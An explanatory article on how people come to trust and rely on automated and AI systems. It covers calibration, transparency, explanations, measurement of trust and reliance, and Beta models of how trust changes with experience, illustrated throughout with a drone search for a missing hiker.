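# Human trust in autonomous systems: how transparency, explanations and situation awareness affect it when people and AI work together

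## Trust, reliance, transparency and situation awareness

Human trust in autonomous systems is a topic in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering concerned with people who work with machines. These people decide many times a day whether to let a system act or take over from it, and whether to follow its advice. Pilots make these decisions about autopilots, and plant operators make them about automatic controllers. More recently, people have begun to make them about AI programs that advise them, work with them as teammates, or carry out long tasks under their supervision.

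Trusting automation too much or too little can cause problems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected the automated controllers and so reduced their benefit.

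A search for a missing hiker can illustrate all of these cases. A coordinator works in a command post while several drones fly over the hills. The drones send her proposed routes, such as leaving the ridge to search the gully to the east. She can accept a proposal or send the drone elsewhere. She cannot work through the wind readings, maps and camera images behind each proposal because more keep coming. She loses daylight if she accepts a bad proposal or rejects a good one.

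### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Both conditions matter, because the coordinator would have little need for trust if she could already see the hiker on camera, or if the flight were only a drill. Reliance is a behavior, such as accepting the route or letting a drone fly on without checking it.

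Some writers draw the line between trust and reliance differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's much-cited 1995 definition equates trust with a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, and others define trust as the act itself. Lee and See use a sequence from Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior when circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude because behavior also depends on other things. Whether the coordinator accepts a route, for example, also depends on her confidence in her own judgment, the time she has, and her workload, which is the mental effort the task demands. A researcher who defines trust as the act counts all of these as trust. *Trust Us* compares the attitude and intention definitions and reconciles them by adding risk. In its account, a person weighs her attitude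 against the risk she perceives, and the result is her willingness to rely. The coordinator may have the same attitude toward a drone at noon and at dusk, but follow it into a narrow gully only at noon because she perceives more risk at dusk.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it, such as how the drones' last ten routes turned out. Process is how the system works and whether that method suits the situation. A program that ranks search areas by distance from the hiker's last phone signal may suit the first hours of a search but not the third day. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the present job falls within what they intended. In a search for a hiker, purpose gives little reason to trust a drone designed to inspect power lines, however good its record. People also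 infer one ground from another, for example by taking a good record as a sign of a sound method. Trust that rests on a single ground tends to be fragile. If the coordinator knows only the drones' record, she has no other reason to trust them when they fail.

This information can affect the coordinator's trust in three ways. She may reason analytically from how the drones choose a path. She may also reason by analogy, giving a drone that reports in a pilot's phrases some of the trust she gives to pilots. And she may feel uneasy because a drone clipped a tree an hour ago and frightened her. Analogy and feeling can both change her trust even when the quality of the drones' routes stays the same.

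Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the current situation. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Researchers have several formulas for measuring the gap. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if the drones go from excellent to mediocre and the coordinator's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If the coordinator's trust is highly specific, she trusts the drones to fly in open country but doubts them under trees, and her trust drops when fog comes in, before anything has gone wrong.

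In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". In a single decision, over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rarely the event to be detected occurs. Suppose a drone develops a motor fault on one flight in a hundred, and its warning light comes on for 95 percent of the flights with a fault and 5 percent of the flights without. Over 10,000 flights, the coordinator will see 95 true warnings and 495 false ones. Fewer than one in six warnings is real, so she might stop looking at the light. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. Designers and managers are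 to blame for abuse, which can lead operators into both misuse and disuse.

Calibrated trust does not by itself prevent these errors. Suppose four in five of the system's proposals are good, and the coordinator's own guesses are right less often. If she knows that figure exactly and nothing else, she does best to follow every proposal, and she will still be wrong one time in five. To do better, she needs discrimination, which is how much more often a person follows the system when it is right than when it is wrong. Someone who accepts nine in ten of the good routes and nine in ten of the bad ones has no discrimination. To discriminate, the coordinator needs some sign, when she chooses, of which proposals are bad.

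### Situation awareness and mental models

Part of that sign comes from knowing what is going on. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, adopt Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report mainly about military teams. The definition has three levels. At the first, perception, the coordinator sees that a drone's battery is at 40 percent. At the second, comprehension, she understands that 40 percent will not get the drone through the gully and back against this headwind. At the third, projection, she foresees that nobody will be watching the gully in ten minutes. Designers have since built a widely used model of transparency on these levels.

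Uncertainty can enter at each of them. The National Academies cite a scheme by Endsley and Jones in which the data may be missing or stale, the system may combine or classify them wrongly, and its forecast may be inaccurate. The decision is also uncertain, since the chosen route may not lead to the hiker even if the forecast is correct. The coordinator cannot tell from a single figure such as "80 percent confident" which of these is in doubt. She can ask for a new battery reading if the last one is an hour old, but she can do much less about a poor wind forecast.

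Situation awareness goes out of date within minutes, but a mental model lasts longer. A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works and where it fails, which they use to explain what the system has done and predict what it will do. The coordinator might know, for example, that these drones underestimate wind in narrow valleys. She brings that knowledge to every search, and it lets her draw the right conclusion from the battery reading, which she could otherwise misread even with all the data on the screen.

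### Transparency, explanation and justification

The word "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In the older one, a tool is transparent when its user stops noticing it. If the coordinator takes over one drone and flies it by hand, on a video link with no perceptible delay, she looks through the drone at the hillside. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this "seeing-through" and contrast it with "seeing-into", where the interface lets a person see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, draw a similar distinction and note a tension between the two, since a user who is seeing through a tool has to turn her attention back to it to see into it. They want designers to provide for both. Seeing into the system matters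 more for decisions about reliance, though, because the coordinator can hardly judge a drone she has stopped noticing.

The National Academies divide this kind of transparency into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives a real-time view of the system's actions, which supports situation awareness. The coordinator's screen might show each drone's current task, its planned path and the software's confidence in its wind estimate. Explainability provides, in retrospect, the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation, which supports the user's mental model of the system. In the committee's view, people under time pressure decide mostly from the display, while explanations improve their mental model and so help with situation awareness on later occasions. When people have time to read and think, both can inform the decision directly.

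This is the committee's opinion rather than a measured result, and its report records disagreement over it. Some researchers argue that real-time displays will matter more for systems that keep learning, since an operator's mental model from last month's training may no longer match the system. Others reply that operators in demanding conditions have no attention to spare for reviewing a machine's reasoning, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing. How much a busy operator can take in may well vary from job to job. Designers therefore have to decide when to give an explanation (before the task, before an action, during it or afterwards) and its granularity, meaning how finely to divide it and how much detail to include.

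A justification is an explanation meant to show that a particular recommendation or action is right, usually when it differs from what the person expected. Suppose the coordinator expects a drone to finish searching the ridge, but the software proposes the gully instead. A general explanation would be that the software considers terrain, wind and the last phone signal. A justification would be that in twenty minutes the rising wind will be too strong to fly in the gully, and the ridge can wait.

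The National Academies do not treat justification as a separate category. They define explanations as information about the reasons for an action, generally given afterwards to improve understanding, but they allow two exceptions that come close to justification. An explanation may anticipate a question, and so arrive with the decision or even before it. Someone may also demand an explanation to check the reasoning, as a teacher does with a student.

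Explanations and justifications have different aims, so they should be judged differently. An explanation has worked if the coordinator can afterwards predict the drones better, including when they will go wrong. A justification should help her judge the current route, making it easier to accept a good one and reject a bad one. If it persuades her equally of both, it has increased her reliance without improving her ability to tell good routes from bad ones.

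People probably most need a system to justify its actions when it draws on more information than they have. The National Academies note that people may then distrust an AI system even though it performs well, because its actions conflict with the limited information they can see. If a drone abandons the ridge because of a wind reading the coordinator hasn't seen, she can't easily tell whether it has a fault.

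### Four kinds of work

How much this matters depends on what the person's job allows her to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, the person judges proposals, as the coordinator does in the basic task and as an air traffic controller does when she accepts or rejects a computer's advice on keeping aircraft apart. The person has to decide on each proposal, so over-reliance and under-reliance are both easy to identify once somebody knows whether the advice was good.

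In supervisory work, the system acts unless the person steps in. A nuclear plant operator may watch a program run the plant and intervene if it stalls. The coordinator would be a supervisor if the drones flew their own routes and she could only override them. A supervisor relies on the system by default, and over-relies on it by doing nothing when she should step in. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a consequence of this, the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and to intervene effectively when she has to.

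Some people can only monitor an autonomous system. The occupant of a self-driving car with no controls can watch the display and form an attitude toward the car, but she cannot act on that attitude during the ride. A transparent display may still improve her situation awareness, but it cannot improve her decisions about when to take over because she has no way to do so.

The fourth arrangement is the team. The National Academies say an AI system can be a team member if it takes on its own role and responsibilities and works interdependently with the others toward a shared goal. A human-autonomy team needs at least one person and one autonomous system that work this way. The drones would qualify if they divided the hillside among themselves and reported sightings while the coordinator directed the ground crew, and if neither could finish the search without the other. The committee stresses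 that a teammate need not be humanlike (people and dogs make good teams) and that the label does not imply any loss of human control.

Some definitions also require a social element. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of how the term is used, reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent collaboration with an element of social bonding, and Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also consider social elements central. The weaker definition is easier to apply because an observer can check roles and dependence without judging whether social bonds exist. Under either definition, the person needs more information. She has to know how the drones are doing, and also who is currently responsible for which task and what her teammates need from her.

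### From display to outcome

These concepts form a chain:

display → understanding → trust → reliance → outcome

The screen shows that the wind is rising in the gully. The coordinator understands that a drone's planned route no longer suits the conditions, trusts the drone less for this flight, and rejects the route, which keeps the drone in the air and searching. Each step depends on the one before it, so a better display helps the search only if every later step also happens. Higher reported trust doesn't prove that people rely on the system more wisely.

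Any of the links can break. The wind reading may be on the screen, but the coordinator misses it because she is talking to the ground crew. She may understand that the wind has made the route doubtful but still trust the drone because it has been right all morning. Or she may trust a proposal and never act on it. Lee and See point out that operators sometimes lack the time to engage automation they trust, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Trust also works backward by affecting where people direct their attention, so a coordinator who trusts the drones completely may stop looking at the display that would have warned her.

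The National Academies, drawing on work by Chiou and Lee, report that calibrated trust alone does not ensure better performance. The drones may follow a well-chosen route and still find nobody. If the coordinator and the drones tend to succeed and fail on the same terrain, it makes little difference whose judgment they follow. She may even be right to rely on a drone that plans routes worse than she would, if that frees her to guide the ground crew to a sighting.

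## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They can ask the coordinator how much she trusts the drones or watch which routes she accepts. Most researchers ask. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. With either method, researchers also need a record of how well the drones performed, because calibration is a match between trust and performance.

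### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that people who scored high on trust scored low on distrust, and concluded that the two are opposite ends of a single scale. Some researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve into one trust score, while others report separate scores for trust and distrust.

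Scharowski and colleagues tested whether a single score can capture both trust and distrust. Their 1,485 participants each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one system worked well and the other failed. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A model with a single trust factor fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although it missed the researchers' target on one measure of fit. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

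If the coordinator gives the drones a low trust score, she may be new to them and have no opinion yet, or she may think they are dangerous. She would probably watch them closely in the first case and ground them in the second, and a researcher could use a distrust score to predict which she would do. Yet Scharowski and colleagues cite a review in which only 6 percent of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust.

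Participants gave much higher trust scores to the systems that worked, so the Jian scale can separate a good system from an obviously bad one. But they only watched, with no decision to make and nothing at stake. The coordinator has to notice smaller differences, such as a drop from nine good routes in ten to eight, and the experiment does not show that trust scores would fall in response.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) also tested the Jian scale in two studies covering a range of AI applications and judged it valid and reliable. They tested a short form as well, because twelve items are often too many for people who have to answer frequently. To avoid interrupting people at all, some researchers try to infer trust from physiological signals. Researchers often change a scale's wording, for example from "the system" to "the AI". Scharowski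 and colleagues warn that any change may alter what a scale measures, so researchers should test the changed scale again.

Other scales are more specific. *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale* (Kopka and colleagues, 2025) covers only health advice from AI and scores trust and distrust separately. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn and colleagues, 2021) describes a 19-item scale whose subscales include the system's reliability, the person's understanding of it and its developers' intentions. These roughly match Lee and See's three grounds for trust: performance, process and purpose. A low score on one subscale could show a designer which ground is missing.

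Kohn and colleagues also describe a scale for robots on which people estimate percentages, such as how much of the time a robot will do what it should. This is useful for calibration because the estimate can be compared directly with the robot's record, unlike a score of 5.5 out of 7. If the coordinator expects 90 percent of the drones' routes to be good and 80 percent are, she overestimates them by 10 percentage points.

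### Two reliance rates

Reliance is easier to observe than trust, but it isn't obvious what to count. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for two simple measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the person's final choice matches the system's. It can be high even if the coordinator ignores the drones, since she may have picked the same routes herself. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's choice. This excludes coincidental agreement, but it counts a switch to a bad route the same as a switch to a good one.

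Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate good switches from bad ones. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. The researchers calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

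Under-reliance lowers the first rate, and over-reliance lowers the second. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on.

Discrimination is the rate at which a person follows correct advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagree. The first rate is relative AI reliance, and the second is 100 percent minus relative self-reliance. Discrimination is 100 points for someone who follows all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, and zero for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

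Either rate can mislead on its own. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI. Those who saw no explanations resisted wrong advice 72 percent of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognize it. But the same group switched to correct advice only 30 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, so their discrimination was under 2 points. They seem to have resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted most advice.

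Low discrimination may not be the person's fault, because some errors follow no pattern. Schemmer and colleagues call these random errors and distinguish them from systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn, such as the drones' trouble with wind in narrow valleys.

### A worked example with 100 proposals

Suppose that the coordinator makes 100 decisions about where to send a drone. Each time, she marks her own choice before she sees the software's proposal. The outcomes, once somebody has checked them, are as follows:

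- On 58 proposals, she and the software are both right.
- On 12, only she is right.
- On 22, only the software is right.
- On 8, neither is right.

She would be right 70 times alone, and the software 80 times. If she keeps her choice when both are right and stays wrong when both are wrong, her results depend only on the 34 disagreements in which exactly one of them is right. The table compares her results when the software only proposes a route and when it also explains the proposal.

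| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice after her own error | 11 of 22 (50%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Resists wrong advice when she was right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Follows wrong advice when she was right | 3 of 12 (25%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Final decisions that are right | 58 + 11 + 9 = 78 | 58 + 18 + 4 = 80 |
| Discrimination | 50 − 25 = 25 points | 82 − 67 = about 15 points |

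With explanations, her accuracy rises from 78 to 80 percent, but she gets worse at judging the software. She accepts seven more good proposals and five more bad ones. Her accuracy rises because the software is right more often than she is when they disagree. As long as that holds, any change that makes her more likely to accept its proposals will tend to raise her accuracy. If the software were right in only 12 of the disagreements and she were right in 22, the same acceptance rates with and without explanations would mean that explanations lowered her accuracy from about 80.5 percent to about 75.

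She could also have reached 80 percent by accepting every proposal without looking. If she had told every correct proposal from every wrong one, she would have reached 92 percent. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. She fails by that standard in both conditions, because the software reaches 80 percent by itself.

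The choice of measure can therefore determine whether the explanations appear to help. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers report correct reliance on the AI and correct reliance on oneself separately, add them up, take a ratio, or treat them as two dimensions. When they are added up, the coordinator improves with explanations, from 20 correct decisions in the 34 disagreements to 22. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) instead divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. On this measure she does worse with explanations, as her ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.2.

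In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised one of Schemmer's rates and lowered the other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers warn against concluding that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between the two.

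Accuracy is still the most common measure. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 16 reported accuracy, ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Ten of the 22 also counted cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. By that method, all 58 of the proposals that the coordinator and the software both got right would count as appropriate reliance, even if she had ignored the software.

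### Whether trust and reliance are one construct

Neither reliance rate measures what the coordinator thinks of the drones, yet many researchers describe such rates as measures of trust. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. Scharowski and colleagues go further, arguing that a study that records only behavior does not measure trust.

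Researchers have long measured trust calibration by counting how often users accept a system's proposals, and some definitions support this. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, who defined trust calibration as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) defines it as a process in which a supervisor decides, case by case, whether to trust a recommendation. A researcher who accepts either definition is not wrong to count accepted proposals, so the dispute over this measure is partly about what "trust calibration" means.

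Trust and reliance tend to move together, but either could stand in for the other only if they always did. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), people judged financial advice, and their trust ratings were the strongest correlate of how far they intended to rely on it. This is weak evidence about behavior, because intentions were also reported on a questionnaire and people may try to answer consistently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire answers and their actual tendency to follow the AI's advice, so the answers explained about 18 percent of the variation in behavior.

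Some of the rest may be noise, because a few decisions per person give only a rough estimate of their habits. But trust and reliance also have different causes. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they relied on it because it was available in the middle of the night. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

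Trust and reliance can respond differently to the same design change. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the rate at which people switched to correct advice from 30 to 39 percent, while average trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7. By contrast, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system brought people's confidence closer to its actual reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so measuring only advice-taking would have missed the change in confidence.

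It therefore makes sense to measure trust and reliance separately. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, recorded whether people said they would trust the system with similar judgments, whether they agreed with its verdict, and whether they spotted errors in its reasoning.

### Whether one rating can show calibration

Even a study that measures trust separately may ask about it only once, at the end. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) treats calibration as distinct from the level of trust, and an average rating measures only the level. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

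Even when a rating is in the right units, it can be accurate overall but wrong for particular conditions. Suppose that half of the software's 100 proposals concern open country and half concern woodland. It is right on 48 of the 50 in open country (96 percent) and 32 of the 50 in woodland (64 percent). The coordinator correctly estimates that it is right 80 percent of the time. But if she applies that figure everywhere, her trust has no specificity, in Lee and See's terms, and she underestimates the software's accuracy by 16 points in open country and overestimates it by 16 points in woodland.

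*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) sets boundaries for "adequate" trust scores, drawing on people's own descriptions, which ranged from complete distrust to complete trust. These boundaries could help a designer notice unusually trusting users. However, they cannot establish calibration without information about the system, because a score that suits a drone whose routes are good 95 percent of the time would be too high for one whose routes are good 60 percent of the time.

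It is better to ask people to rate their trust repeatedly, because a single rating can't show how trust changes from case to case. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated their trust in each of 15 predictions and also estimated how accurate each one was. The trust ratings and accuracy estimates had a correlation of 0.87. People who rate their trust in one prediction may therefore be reporting little more than how likely they think it is to be right. If so, researchers lose little by asking for that estimate directly, and they can compare it with the prediction's actual accuracy.

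*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that labels a person's state at each step as over-trust, under-trust or well calibrated. Of the 144 steps logged, 55 counted as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated. These totals depend partly on how the researchers designed the test. They set a different threshold for each of the three scenarios. They also started every session in under-trust, so short sessions will tend to contain a larger share of it. Measuring trust at each step answers the objection to a single rating, but a study that does this should also report how the results change with other thresholds.

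### Whether calibration is the right aim

Benk and Sokol raise a more basic objection, which is that trusting a tool that is right can still lead to a bad decision. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which of two paths to take before a storm arrives. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. It is right about the distance, but distance is only one of the things that matter. The left path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head.

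They argue that calibration makes sense only when three conditions hold. Somebody must be able to say whether the AI's output was correct. The standard of correctness must stay stable, which it may not if the AI changes what the person wants. The goals and options must be fixed in advance. Decision theorists call such problems "small worlds". In a "large world", people don't know all the options or consequences, and much of the difficulty is working out what the decision is about. Following a tool's advice is then only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or asked someone more experienced.

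Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition. Guo and colleagues offered one in 2024, which assumes that the value of each outcome is known and compares people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker. Hullman and colleagues add that without such a framework, researchers can describe what people do but cannot rigorously judge whether they did it well. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only because someone has already settled what the decision problem is. They propose judging the process of a decision instead of its outcome, but admit that few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however sound his reasoning was.

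Their objection limits the use of calibration more than it defeats it, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Large problems often contain smaller questions whose answers can be checked. The coordinator may never learn whether searching the gully first was the best plan, especially if nobody finds the hiker, but she can learn whether the drone had enough battery to return and whether its wind forecast was accurate. Her trust in the software can be well or badly calibrated on those points. A study that measures only those points does not show that her overall plan was good.

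### What a study has to record

To support a claim that trust is calibrated, researchers have to measure trust and performance in comparable units and for the same situations. For the drones, that could mean asking the coordinator how many of the next ten routes will be good in open country, and how many under trees, and then counting how many are. They should repeat the questions, because both the system's performance and her opinion of it may change. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies look at isolated interactions and show little about how reliance develops.

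To support a claim about discrimination, researchers need to record, for each decision, the person's own choice before the advice, the advice, the final choice, and which of these were correct. They should publish the number of cases behind each percentage as well as the percentage itself. The 34 disagreements in the worked example are too few to tell whether one coordinator's discrimination fell, since chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points. Researchers would need many more decisions, or many more people, to find out.

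Bad advice is the hardest part to collect because a good system rarely gives it. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that their AI, which was 86 percent accurate, was wrong on half of them. That gave them enough errors to estimate both rates, but it also meant that participants' trust ratings applied to a much less accurate system than the real one. Researchers who select cases this way need to report the system's accuracy both overall and on the selected cases.

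Asking people for an initial choice may change how they behave. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this, but a coordinator with several drones in the air does not normally write down her own route before reading a proposal. Doing so may make her think harder than usual, and the study may then understate how much she over-relies on the drones at work. Asking for her choice on a random sample of proposals would disturb her less. The choice of participants also matters, and 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. Seven used a simulated AI.

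Researchers should state before the study what counts as a correct decision and how much harm each kind of error does. In the worked example, the explanations led participants to accept seven more good routes and five more bad ones. If rejecting a good route wastes ten minutes of searching and accepting a bad one loses a drone, the explanations could make the search worse even though they raised accuracy by two percentage points.

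## How trust changes with experience

Most of the coordinator's trust in the drones comes from watching what they do over many flights. Yet researchers have usually asked about trust only once, which Guo and Yang (2020) call a "snapshot" view in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 164 comparisons from 30 studies and found that the factors under study changed trust by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The average was 0.53 for features of the automation and 0.49 for features of the person. Correlations from 16 studies showed a wider gap, at 0.41 for the automation and 0.16 for the person. There were too few results on the environment to estimate its effect. The averages show that the system matters at least as much as the person who uses it,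 though the studies predate today's AI assistants. These averages can't predict how far someone's trust will fall after a failure such as a drone crash, or how long it will take to recover.

### Why a failure counts for more

Guo and Yang identify three patterns in the few studies that followed trust over time. A person's trust at any moment depends heavily on their trust a moment earlier. A system's failure usually changes trust more than its success does. Trust also stabilizes as the person keeps working with the same system.

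Failures may affect trust more than successes because they are more informative about a system that mostly succeeds. Suppose the coordinator receives new drones that are equally likely to be a good model, whose routes are good 95 percent of the time, or a poor model, whose routes are good 70 percent of the time. She learns little from one good route, since both models usually produce them. But the poor model is six times as likely to produce a bad route (30 percent against 5 percent). After one bad route, she should put the odds at six to one that she has the poor model, and she will need about six good routes in a row to return to even odds. It is therefore reasonable for her trust to fall quickly and recover slowly.

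How much people rely on a system also depends on how serious a failure would be. If one bad route can lose a drone, an operator may stop relying on drones she still considers fairly reliable. Failures are also easier to notice and remember than uneventful flights, so she may come to overestimate how often they happen.

People do not always rely less on an automated system after a failure. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

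### The Beta model

Guo and Yang built the three regularities into a formula. Their model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values represent the person's trust before any experience with the system. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. The formula gives the mean of that distribution.

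Suppose the coordinator starts with *a* = *b* = 2, each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*.

| | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 8 successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After 1 failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After 15 more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

Eight successes raised her trust from 0.50 to 0.83, but restoring it to that level after one failure takes 15 more. Later failures lower her trust less because the totals are larger. If the first failure came after 100 successes, her trust would fall only from 0.98 to 0.95. The asymmetry also reverses when trust is very low. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, her trust is 0.20, and a success raises it more than another failure lowers it.

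Guo and Yang use the formula to show that trust settles at a fixed level if the system's reliability stays the same. That level can be well below the reliability itself. If 80 percent of the drones' flights succeed, the coordinator's trust will approach

(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.57

If successes and failures added equal amounts, her trust score would approach 0.80. So if the score is read as an estimate of how often the drones succeed, she will underestimate them however long she works with them. More experience makes her trust steadier but does not calibrate it. The formula can't establish that real operators underestimate drones like this, because a person who reports trust of 0.57 may not mean that she expects 57 percent of flights to succeed.

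Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. The participants steered four drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, with help from a detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. They rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because Guo and Yang removed behavioral data that the older models could have used. For most participants, the model fit best when it gave a failure more weight than a success.

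### What the running totals leave out

The model lets each person have their own starting values and amounts, but some of the 39 participants still hardly fit it. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung up and down, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported very low trust on almost every trial, and a better detector would probably not have changed that within the hour.

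The model also assumes that the system clearly succeeds or fails, that the person learns the result immediately, and that the system's ability never changes. Often none of these assumptions holds for the coordinator. A route may cover most of the gully but miss one corner, and she may learn only the next day that the hiker was there. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, relax one of these assumptions by grading performance on a scale. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors and chose how far apart the robots should spread, which traded speed against the chance of detecting someone. Their model applies different rules above and below a performance threshold, so it can represent a person whose trust falls quickly and rises slowly. They suggest that a system could use model settings from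 a group of similar people to estimate someone's trust without asking them often.

The Beta model also leaves out task difficulty. A bad route across open country on a calm day is stronger evidence of a fault than a bad route under trees in a storm, but the model adds the same amount to *b* for both and has the same expectation for easy and hard flights.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) instead propose a model based on memory in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*. In this model, a person stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. When facing a new decision, the person recalls similar experiences and blends their outcomes into an expectation, with recent and frequent experiences counting most. The coordinator could therefore expect good routes in open country and bad ones in woodland, a distinction that a single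 total cannot capture.

Lebiere and colleagues developed the model with data from people searching aerial images for a target. Participants could ask for a hint from an automated assistant, which answered at once but was right only 70 percent of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. After the same amount of experience, the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's ratings. The drawback of the extra realism is that a researcher has to decide which features of a situation people use to judge whether two cases are similar.

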